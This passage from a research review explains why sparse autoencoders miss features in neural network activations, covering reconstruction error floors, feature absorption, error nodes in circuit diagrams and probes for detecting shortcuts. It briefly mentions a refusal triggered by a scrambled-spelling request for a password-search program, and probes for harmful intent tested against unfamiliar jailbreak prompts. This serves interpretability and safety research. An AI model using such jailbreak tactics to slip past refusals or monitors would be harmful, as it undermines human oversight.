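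A third simplification left the queries and keys unchanged but directed all of each token's attention to the single best match. The simplified model behaved like the original on every test except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate and so made the original look better than it was. The original sometimes found the right bracket but also gave too much weight to others, and the simplification removed that mistake.

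The single-match version's error is worse for an auditor looking for shortcuts the network has learned, because it would hide a real failure. The reduced vectors would lead the auditor to predict failures that the network doesn't have, but a test on new data would correct that. Similarly, in the bird example, the reconstruction identified a waterbird on land when the network could not.

Friedman and colleagues then applied the first method to larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions, simplifying one attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) at a time. Among the characters that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model matched it more often in Java than in JavaScript, PHP or Go. It matched the original at least as often on more deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, possibly because the surrounding code gives other clues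 to which bracket comes next.

The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and keywords. Simplifying one head, which appears to copy earlier text, cut agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the unfamiliar languages. So simplification did the most damage where the model had to use a particular piece of information precisely, and the least where nearby text offered several ways to guess the answer. Many image shortcuts would be closer to the second case, since a background offers a cue at almost every point.

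Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations for the gaps. The data used to fit the simplification may not have contained the relevant variation, in which case refitting the simplification on unfamiliar inputs should help. Or the feature may vary so weakly that the simplification drops it even when the data contains that variation. Refitting would help much less in that case.

### Sparse autoencoders on artificial activations

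Lampinen and colleagues expected SAEs to share some of these biases but didn't test any. Others, including Korznikov and colleagues, have since tried SAEs on artificial activations built from known features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, one popular SAE design explained 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a closely matching latent.

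This can happen even when explained variance is high. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, generated activations of 64 numbers from 256 features, with an average of four to eight present at a time. In some settings, certain features appeared only when a particular other feature did, a pattern that theory predicts will make an SAE merge the two. Across 200 training runs, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none found all the features and none merged a pair. Even in the best setting, only 3.6% of the features had a closely matching latent. Training for twice as long in one setting made no real difference, and none of 3,300 further runs with a standard training method found all the features or merged a pair.

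Here almost nothing was left in the residual. The SAEs had spread each feature over many latents, and typically had at least 75 active at once. This is more than the number of dimensions in the activation, so accurate reconstruction was weak evidence that the SAEs had found any of the features. If one of the 256 features were a shortcut, it would survive a splice test and a probe could probably read it from $\hat{h}$, but someone reading the latents' labels would probably miss it. Plascencia used only the simplest SAE design, and TopK SAEs do much better in some tests. Still, the result shows that trained SAEs can end up far from the dictionary that is best in theory, so arguments about which features are worth a dictionary entry don't fully predict what an SAE will learn.

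When features are correlated, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that is allowed too few active latents can learn the wrong features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from five features, with two present on average, and made the first feature correlate with each of the others. An SAE that could use two active latents on average learned all five features correctly. When it was limited to an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed some of the first, even though training had started from the correct features. In a larger example, about 11 of 50 features were present at a time, but the SAE could use only 5 latents. Its squared error after training was 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE given the true features, so picking the SAE with the lower error would mean discarding the correct one.

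A background that often, but not always, accompanies an object could therefore end up partly inside the object's latent. An auditor might label such a latent "waterbird" without learning that water contributes to it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that most SAEs in use allow too few active latents, which would make such mixing common. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether SAEs trained from different starting points find the same features, reports that an SAE with too few active latents either merges true features or ignores some of them.

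The largest of these tests, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), is meant to imitate a language model more closely. It uses 16,384 features in activations of 768 numbers, with correlations among the features and hierarchies such as animal, dog and retriever. It scores each latent as a detector for its closest feature using F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAE design averaged about 0.88. Probes trained on the activations, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. This is a readout gap, because the activations contained information that the SAE failed to extract, though training a probe requires knowing which feature to look for. The SAE design that explained the most variance recovered features poorly, and the design that recovered them best explained variance poorly. Strengthening the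 correlations between features also raised explained variance while slightly lowering F1.

One standard SAE score is meant to measure something close to shortcut detection. Researchers train a probe on deliberately biased data, such as a set in which every doctor is male, then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calculated this score for SAEs whose true quality was known. When the test switched off many latents, SAEs that had more accurately recovered the features tended to score worse. On a real language model, the score with 500 latents switched off fell as SAE training continued. A good result on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has isolated a shortcut.

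Artificial activations don't come from a network, so they can't show whether a recovered feature affects a network's output. Menon and Krueger (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained SAEs on transformers that had learned artificial languages, including balanced brackets and a simple English grammar. Many latents were interpretable, but some that tracked a known feature of the input had no causal effect on the model's behavior. An SAE can therefore include signals the network doesn't use, in addition to leaving out some of those it uses.

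### From small networks to large ones

The parity network has four hidden layers, and Friedman and colleagues' bracket models have two. Both groups say that larger models may behave differently. Lampinen and colleagues found that deeper networks had a somewhat larger gap between easy and hard features, while width had little effect. They also cite work on ResNets trained on ordinary photographs, which found that simpler features tend to be learned earlier and to affect the network's decisions more, though complex features also contribute.

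The SAE tests may be too easy, because they assume that every feature is a direction in activation space, which is the case SAEs are designed for. A design that fails on them is therefore unlikely to do better on a real model. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they correlate, so the recovery rates aren't estimates for real models.

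Large language models do show a mismatch between variance and use. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) compares the 128 highest-variance directions at the 15th block of the language model Mistral with the 128 that correlate best with the output of the 31st. The two sets overlap by only 4%, and the second set predicts the 31st block's output better. But the paper also reports that, averaged over tokens, GPT-2's output is about equally sensitive to all 768 dimensions of its activations. The paper defines importance as variance times sensitivity, so this result would make the high-variance directions the important ones, which seems to contradict its title. Quemy found a more direct mismatch in GPT-2 by pushing activations the same distance in different directions. Pushes along the eight highest-variance directions changed the output about a fifth as much as pushes in random directions did.

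Neither experiment shows what the low-variance directions contain. In the parity network, they contained a legitimate feature that the network learned slowly, but the researchers had built that feature into the task.

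## Measurements of what sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct

Researchers don't have a list of a large language model's features, but they can pick something the model has clearly learned and look for a matching latent, or study the residual itself.

### Missing London boroughs

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance and averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token. The model could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025).

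Rarity is a likely reason, since Templeton and colleagues found that how large a dictionary must be to have a latent for a concept depends on how often the concept appears. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use. The case is therefore weak evidence about what a dictionary of 34 million latents could hold if all of them were used.

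The reconstruction may still preserve information about a borough that has no latent. The SAE might rebuild the activation for "Lewisham" from latents for London, local government and parts of the word, and come close to the original. A search of the latents would then find none for Lewisham, though a probe might detect it in $\hat{h}$. The missing boroughs are therefore gaps in the dictionary, but not necessarily in the reconstruction.

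In chess, SAEs can similarly be compared against a full description of the board. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best SAEs scored 0.48 for how well their latents identified properties of the board, while linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98. A linear classifier could therefore read from the activations most of what the SAEs' latents failed to identify.

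### Predicting the error from the activation

If the residual were random, nothing in the activation would predict it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested this in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, using publicly available SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens each and skipped the first 200 tokens of every passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. That left about 247,000 activations. They fit their regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

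One regression predicted the size of the error. It multiplies the activation by a fixed vector $a$ and adds a constant:

$$a \cdot h + c \approx \|e\|^2$$

In most settings, the full activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared error, though it did worse in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the activation's length or the model's prediction loss, did much worse. The token's identity predicted the error better than the full activation only in the first few layers.

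Missing features would produce this pattern. Suppose an SAE reconstructs everything except two features, which have strengths of 3 and 1 when present and are orthogonal to each other and to all other features. The squared error is 9 when only the stronger feature is present, 1 when only the weaker one is, 10 when both are and 0 when neither is. If $a$ is 3 along the first feature's direction, 1 along the second's and 0 in all other directions, $a \cdot h$ equals the squared error in every case. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction would be less exact.

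The other regression predicted the whole error vector, using a matrix $B$ and a constant vector $b$:

$$Bh + b \approx e$$

Here the $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72%, and it fell as SAEs got wider or used more latents per token. The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, so the researchers checked whether $B$ was only correcting for this difference in length. If it were, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The similarity was about 0.5, so $B$ was capturing more than the difference in length.

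Engels and colleagues summarise this by calling about half of the error vector predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the $R^2$ is an average that weights all of the activation's coordinates equally, regardless of their variance. It may therefore differ from the share of the total error that the regression predicts.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the residual into two parts:

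$$e = \underbrace{(Bh + b)}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bh - b)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Engels and colleagues then measured how much of the activation remained unexplained after they added the linear error back to the reconstruction:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2(h,\ \hat{h} + Bh + b)$$

For example, if an SAE leaves 24% of the variance unexplained and the regression accounts for half of that, the nonlinear FVU is 12%.

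At a middle layer of each Gemma model, the nonlinear FVU stayed roughly constant as the dictionary got wider, if the number of active latents was held fixed. Nearly all the improvement came from a smaller linear error. At some other layers, the nonlinear part seemed to shrink a little with wider dictionaries, but there were fewer SAEs to compare. Allowing more active latents reduced the nonlinear part.

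Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's errors well, though less well when the two differed more in size. On a sample of individual tokens, the linear error shrank as the SAEs got wider, while the nonlinear error hardly changed.

Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error to see whether the two differ in kind. Both errors came from an SAE for which they were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. The linear-error SAE's latents also scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability, measured by how well a language model could predict when a latent was active from its description.

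These differences are modest. The second SAE still explained 41% of the nonlinear error, and how much structure that implies is unclear without knowing how well an SAE would do on pure noise. A separate test gave the same ranking, with the size of the nonlinear error harder to predict from the activation than the size of the linear error.

Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error affected the model's predictions. When the researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on the reconstruction plus one part of the error, each part recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part may have recovered slightly more.

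### What linear predictability implies about missing features

Engels and colleagues suggest that the residual has three sources:

$$e = \text{absent features} + \text{dense component} + \text{introduced error}$$

Absent features are those without a dictionary entry. The dense component is anything in the activation that a few directions can't capture, such as noise. Introduced error arises when the SAE gets the strength or direction of a feature slightly wrong. They think the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

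They tested this interpretation on activations whose contents they knew. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as original activations and ran them through the SAE again with some latents removed. They added noise either to the SAE's input, to simulate the dense component, or to its output, to simulate the introduced error. Their estimates of these two quantities correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method failed on artificial activations built from 100,000 random directions, even without added noise. It is therefore reliable only if real activations resemble SAE reconstructions, which nobody has established for the part that SAEs fail to reconstruct.

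There is direct evidence that smaller SAEs miss some features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, choosing latents with no close match in the smaller dictionary. This cut the squared error by about 10%.

Linear predictability by itself is weaker evidence. In the earlier bird example, the one-component PCA summary dropped the second coordinate, which recorded the background. The residual is a linear function of the activation, so a regression predicts it with an $R^2$ of 100%. But the $R^2$ would also be 100% if that coordinate held random noise, because the noise would be part of the activation that the regression uses as input. The score shows that the summary lost something that a linear map can pick out, but not whether it was a feature or whether the network used it.

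A low score doesn't rule out missing features either. If a missing feature's direction overlaps with the directions of features the SAE already has, a linear map can't fully separate them, and part of the missing feature ends up in the nonlinear error. A background cue without a dictionary entry would probably appear mainly in the linear error, and a wider SAE might capture it. But an auditor couldn't tell from either $R^2$ that the cue was there.

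### The error floor

Widening the dictionary seems to have a limit. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4. For a dictionary of $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time, they found that the unexplained variance follows

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-\alpha(k)} + B(k)$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second, $B(k)$, is a floor that depends only on the number of active latents. The fitted floor is about 0.20 for 32 active latents and 0.18 for 128.

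Engels and colleagues fitted a similar curve to SAEs with about 60 active latents at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

According to this formula, the FVU falls from 0.31 with 16,000 latents to 0.22 with a million, and reaching 0.19 would take about 850 million. Shi and colleagues stress that the floor is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested, not a proven limit. The real curve might keep falling very slowly.

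Gao and colleagues didn't initially expect a floor on the error. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which an SAE can hardly compress. The exponents they fitted imply that doubling the dictionary size would cut the error by about a sixth on GPT-2 activations but by less than 3% on random noise. The error from a noisy component would therefore look almost constant as the dictionary grew.

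Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, give some independent evidence of noise. They found that different models represent common words more similarly than rare ones, in a pattern consistent with noise that halves each time a word's frequency quadruples. They attribute this noise to a shortage of training examples. They didn't examine what SAEs leave out, but such noise would give rare words larger residuals even if the SAE missed no features.

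Engels and colleagues think that introduced error also contributes to the floor. One possible cause was that the SAEs had good dictionaries but activated the wrong latents. To test this, the researchers kept the dictionaries and selected the active latents with a slower, more careful search. This cut total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so poor selection explains little of that part.

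Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, propose that SAE reconstruction error comes from the shape of the activations. If the activations lie on a curved surface, an SAE has to approximate it with straight directions. They examined 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma models and found that the geometry of a layer's activations helped to predict how quickly a wider dictionary reduced the error. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. The surface's number of dimensions governed how quickly the error fell, and its curvature governed how much error remained at the largest dictionary size tested.

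Curvature alone doesn't guarantee a permanent floor on the error, as Shi and colleagues point out. If the points lie on a circle of radius 1 and the SAE uses one latent at a time, with evenly spaced directions, the largest squared error is $\sin^2(\pi/N)$ for $N$ latents, which is about 0.15 for 8 latents and 0.0015 for 80. But halving the distance between neighbouring directions takes about twice as many latents on a curve and about a thousand times as many on a ten-dimensional surface. The error there could therefore fall so slowly that it seems to have reached a floor.

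If the floor is noise, it may contain no lost cues. If it comes from curvature, the SAE may have split a single quantity into many local pieces and lost its finer variations, so a cue that depended on those variations could be missing from the reconstruction however large the dictionary was. None of these groups tested the floor for a particular cue, and several causes may operate at once.

### Four figures for "dark matter"

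Shi and colleagues collected published figures for the part of a language model that interpretability methods leave unexplained:

| What the researchers measured | Model | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| Variance that an SAE explains | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | At least 65% |
| Unexplained variance for an unlimited dictionary | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 18.6%, extrapolated |
| Weighted paths in circuit diagrams that run through error nodes | An 18-layer language model | 39% |
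| Prompts for which a circuit diagram gave satisfying insight | Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% |

Subtracting each figure from 100% leaves at most 35%, 18.6%, 39% and about 75%. These are fractions of different things, so they don't show that Gemma is better understood than Claude. The last one also depends on what the researchers judged satisfying.

Two scores for the same diagrams can improve by different amounts. Ameisen and colleagues compared a newer method with an older one on the 18-layer model. The newer method raised the share of weighted paths that avoided error nodes from 37% to 61%, but it raised a second score, which counts individual connections instead of whole paths, only from 0.78 to 0.80. Part of the reason for this difference may be that the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3, so each path had fewer chances to pass through an error node.

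### Training on one kind of text

An SAE trained on general text has to spread its dictionary over every subject. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs only on about 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with general SAEs for the same Gemma models. The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance. They had latents for infectious mononucleosis and the hair cells of the ear, while the examples given for a general SAE included latents for the word "often" and for "a" and "an".

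The medical SAEs also left a smaller residual, and a larger proportion of it was nonlinear. This fits the idea that much of a general SAE's linear error consists of features left out because its dictionary has limited space. The test favoured the medical SAEs because they had been trained on the same kind of text, but an auditor who only cares about medical uses can use that advantage.

The data used to fit a summary affects what it keeps. O'Neill and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on general text had no latents for a model's refusals to answer, while SAEs trained on chats did.

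They also conclude that domain-specific SAEs of reasonable size can learn all the features their domain requires. A small linear error isn't enough to show this, because a latent can fail to activate when its feature is present without adding any reconstruction error.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B spells words. One latent was active on most words beginning with S, so it seemed to represent that first letter. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter from the activation. A different latent that tracked the word "short" was active instead.

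The researchers found that this second latent also carried the information about the first letter. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while switching off any other latent had little effect. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, switching the latent off made no significant difference.

They call this *feature absorption*, and it follows from the pressure to use few latents. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation for "short" is $s + w$, and an SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

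| Solution | Active latents on "short" | Reconstruction | Residual | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | One for $s$, one for $w$ | $s + w$ | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbed | One for $s + w$ | $s + w$ | 0 | 1 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the absorbed one has a lower sparsity penalty. (If every dictionary direction must have length 1, the latent needs a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, which is still less than 2.) The "starts with S" latent remains useful for other words, so it keeps its apparent meaning but doesn't activate on "short".

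Absorption can occur even when the dictionary has room for every feature. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. The SAE learned all four correctly when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present.

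Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested. Its rate was the share of words with a given first letter, counting only those a probe identified correctly, on which another latent fired in place of the latent for that letter. Averaged across letters, the rate reached about 35% in some SAEs. It was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents, so widening a dictionary can reduce the residual while making absorption worse.

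The true rate of absorption is uncertain. Chanin and colleagues think their metric underestimates it, because the metric counts only cases where one absorbing latent dominates and the expected latents are completely inactive. Shi and colleagues note that the metric depends on hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of false positives. It also covers only first letters and stops working after layer 17, by which point the model has moved the information to another token.

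A shortcut could be absorbed in the same way. Suppose one clinic inks every mole it photographs, and an SAE has one latent for ink and another for the clinic's distinctive lighting. The lighting latent might absorb the ink, leaving the ink latent inactive on that clinic's pictures. An auditor who switched off the ink latent would see no change on those pictures and might conclude that the classifier didn't use ink there. A small residual would not reveal this, but a probe for ink could still detect the ink in the reconstruction. The auditor could then look for pictures where the probe detects ink but the ink latent is inactive.

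## Does the unexplained part affect what the model does?

Researchers test whether later layers use the residual by removing it, or replacing it with something else of the same size, and seeing how the output changes.

### SAE errors compared with random errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The measure was KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with a random point at the same distance from it as the reconstruction. If only the size of an error mattered, both replacements would change the predictions about equally. In the transformer's residual stream, the SAE's errors changed them 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random ones. The gap was still more than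 twofold when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, so it didn't come only from errors building up across the text.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced this result but argued that the comparison was unfair. A random point can lie in any direction, including ones along which real activations hardly vary. Suppose activations have 1,000 numbers but vary along only 100 directions, and later layers respond only to those. On average, a random error has a tenth of its squared length in those 100 directions. An SAE's error is the difference between an activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it, so nearly all of its length could lie in those directions. It would then do more harm than a random error of the same size, even if nothing else about it were unusual.

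For a more realistic baseline, Lee and Heimersheim generated random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They moved the original activation in the direction of the difference between two of these, by the length of the SAE's error. They also tried the difference between two real activations. At layer 6, both methods changed the predictions about as much as the SAE's errors did. At most other layers, they came closer to the SAE's errors than Gurnee's baseline had. The match varied considerably from layer to layer, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Engels and colleagues say the effect disappeared, which is a little stronger than these results support.

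The reply shows that SAE errors are about as harmful as other realistic errors of their size, not that they are harmless. Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error make the model's predictions worse. But this doesn't prove that the residual contains a feature the model needs, because the reconstruction might also do damage by adding something that wasn't in the original activation.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested SAEs trained to preserve the model's output as well as, or instead of, its activations. These SAEs leave large errors that have little effect on the output. Pushing an activation in the direction of the error hardly changed the model's predictions up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. So a summary trained to preserve what affects the output can omit much of an activation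 without changing the output much, at least on ordinary text.

### Error nodes in circuit diagrams

A splice test gives one number for the whole residual. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wanted to know where in the network the residual matters and for which task. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model, and on the attention and MLP outputs of each layer. (The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) They then treated each latent as a node in the network and each residual as an error node. The residuals accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

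To measure how much a node matters, they used pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", with a score $m$ for how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is" as the next word. The node's *indirect effect* is the change in that score when the model reads the first input but the node takes the value $a_{\text{patch}}$ that it has on the second:

$$\text{IE}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

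An error node gets an effect in the same way as a latent does, so the two can be ranked together.

A *circuit* consists of the nodes with the largest effects. To check whether it accounts for the behaviour, the researchers set every node outside it to that node's average value over the dataset. They then calculated the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

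Here $m(C)$ is the average score with only the circuit $C$ intact, $m(M)$ is the full model's score, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score with every node set to its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with no information about the particular sentence.

In four versions of a subject-verb agreement task, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on average, while about 1,500 individual neurons were needed to account for half. But the small circuits relied on their error nodes. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness a circuit of any size could reach. Removing those at the attention and MLP outputs did less damage, perhaps because the residual stream carries the sum of everything earlier layers have added.

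Marks and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing latents and leaving every error node in place. Removing just a few of the circuit's latents eliminated the model's ability to do the task. The error nodes were therefore necessary but not sufficient, which is evidence against their containing a complete second mechanism for the task.

In the diagrams that Anthropic published in 2025, error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a reader can see that an error node influenced the answer, but not what in the prompt produced it. The 39% share of paths through error nodes given earlier comes from one example prompt and isn't an average for the model. *Circuit Tracing* also contains a harder test, in which the researchers replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs with their readable imitation and used no error nodes. The imitation's reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the modified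 model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out easy prompts, on which the original's confidence was above 80%, and small errors at one layer could grow at the next.

On some prompts, the error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. One user asked for a program that searches for passwords, using scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. They think there were so many error nodes because the prompt was so unlike the text they had used to train the imitation. That is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because the inputs that reveal them are often unusual too.

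### Subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B

Participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tried to find out what error nodes contain. They applied the method of Marks and colleagues to the language model Gemma 2 2B, using sentences such as "The girl that the assistants hate", where the next verb must be singular to match "girl" even though "assistants" is nearer.

A circuit of about 1,000 nodes had an average faithfulness of 0.833, but on some prompts the score was far outside the range from 0 to 1. On most of these prompts, the model barely preferred one verb over the other, which makes the denominator of the faithfulness formula tiny.

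| Prompt | Full model $m(M)$ | Circuit $m(C)$ | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model unsure | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |
| Model confident | 5.0 | 2.65 | 2.35 / 4.7 = 0.5 |

The average of the two is 1.75, which is not a useful description of either prompt. The team therefore kept only the 16,433 prompts, out of 50,538, on which the full model scored above 4. Average faithfulness fell to 0.526.

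This average was also misleading, because the circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the other half. An auditor who saw only the average wouldn't know that on many prompts the model relied on something outside the circuit. The team chose its circuit's nodes with a different approximation from the one used in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, so it doesn't claim that the scores in that paper have the same problem.

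The team next set the residual-stream error nodes at the last token to their averages in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness dropped to 0.13. Doing this to a few neighbouring layers at a time had a much milder effect in the first half of the network. The effect was largest in layers 11 to 18, where averaging the error nodes reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

Layer 18 is also where the circuit has a latent for a plural subject. The team hypothesized that the model builds up this feature over several layers, and that the earlier error nodes hold the intermediate steps. An SAE that works on one layer at a time might have no latent for a half-finished feature. If this is right, restoring the finished feature should recover the model's performance even while the error nodes are averaged out.

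Restoring about 25 latents at layers 18 and 19 raised faithfulness from 0.13 to roughly 0.8. The team had hoped that restoring one latent would recover faithfulness completely, so the result supports a looser version of the hypothesis. The restored values came from a run with the error nodes intact, so the experiment shows that much of the error nodes' effect passes through these latents. It doesn't show what the error nodes contain, because any useful content in them could have produced the same result.

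The error nodes may hold ordinary features that the SAEs missed. The team finds this less convincing, because verb agreement is so common that about a dozen SAEs in a row would have had to miss the same features. The error nodes may also hold remnants of mechanisms that the model learned early in training and later replaced with better ones, but then removing the nodes should have done less damage.

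A commenter suggested that the error nodes might matter only because they keep the activation in the form that later layers normally receive. Without them, the later layers would receive unfamiliar input and fail, even if the missing part had no information about the subject. To test this, the commenter proposed restoring the linear and nonlinear error separately. If the model recovered only when the nonlinear part was restored, this explanation would be more likely.

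The team replied that the error nodes also have an effect when nothing is removed. Giving them the values they would have in a sentence that needs the other verb form pushes the model towards that form. Their values must therefore depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, which is hard to explain if the nodes only keep the activation looking normal. The commenter agreed that this made that explanation much weaker, but thought both explanations could be partly true.

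I think the reply is convincing on the main point, that the model used some of the information the SAEs left out. But that information concerned grammar, which is what the task is about, so the result is evidence that summaries omit useful signals, not that the omitted signals tend to be shortcuts.

### What probes can read from latents

Researchers can also look for lost information with probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes trained on full activations with probes that could use only a small number of SAE latents. The 113 yes-or-no tasks included judging whether a headline appeared on a front page and whether one sentence follows logically from another. Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 9B.

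The researchers expected SAE latents to help when data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe limited to meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn noise. To test this, they trained several kinds of probe for each task and kept the one that did best on validation data. Including probes trained on SAE latents gave no meaningful improvement in any of these cases. With plentiful, balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes slightly lowered average performance on new data.

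Kantamneni and colleagues then changed the inputs in eight of the tasks, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on the changed inputs. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French text. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The latent activated most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

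The researchers checked whether the SAE probes were failing because they had picked up shortcuts. They had a language model read the description of each latent and rank its relevance to the task, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on the changed inputs by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, far less than it had fallen when the inputs changed. The probes seemed to fail mainly because the relevant latents didn't respond to the changed inputs.

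Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar pattern on the safety task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless prompts, some with jailbreak text meant to trick the model into complying. They then tested the probes on prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both the familiar and new kinds of prompt. A probe using five or more SAE latents was also nearly perfect on the familiar kind, but did worse on the new kind. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the gap without closing it.

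The gap between probes on latents and probes on full activations tends to grow on unfamiliar inputs, but the residual isn't necessarily the cause. A probe that uses a few latents can miss information for at least three reasons. The information may be in the residual, it may be in latents the probe wasn't allowed to use, or it may be spread over latents that don't match the concept well. Smith and colleagues found that probes on the whole reconstruction $\hat{h}$, which aren't limited to a few latents, generally did only slightly worse than probes on $h$. Most of what a linear probe needed to detect harmful intent was therefore still in the reconstruction, and the larger losses came from trying to express it with a few latents.

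Marks objected in an online discussion that experiments with few-latent probes don't test whether an SAE has found all of a model's concepts, because even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that it would. They still made basic SAE research a lower priority, citing the probe result and a series of other disappointing ones.

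The AI Safety Camp participants trained probes on the residual. At first, these seemed to detect many properties better than probes on the full activation did, which would have been striking evidence that SAEs discard important information. But when the team switched to a more reliable way of fitting probes, the probes on the full activation performed best.

Even if a probe had succeeded on the residual, that wouldn't have shown that the information was missing from the summary. If a feature has strength 3 and an SAE reconstructs it with strength 2.7, the remaining 0.3 goes into the residual. A probe could then detect the feature in both the residual and the reconstruction.

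### Shortcuts that the latents exposed

Several of the same experiments found shortcuts in the part that SAEs keep. In a task from Kantamneni and colleagues, one latent distinguished human writing from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They removed such differences before the main comparison, which helped the ordinary probes too.

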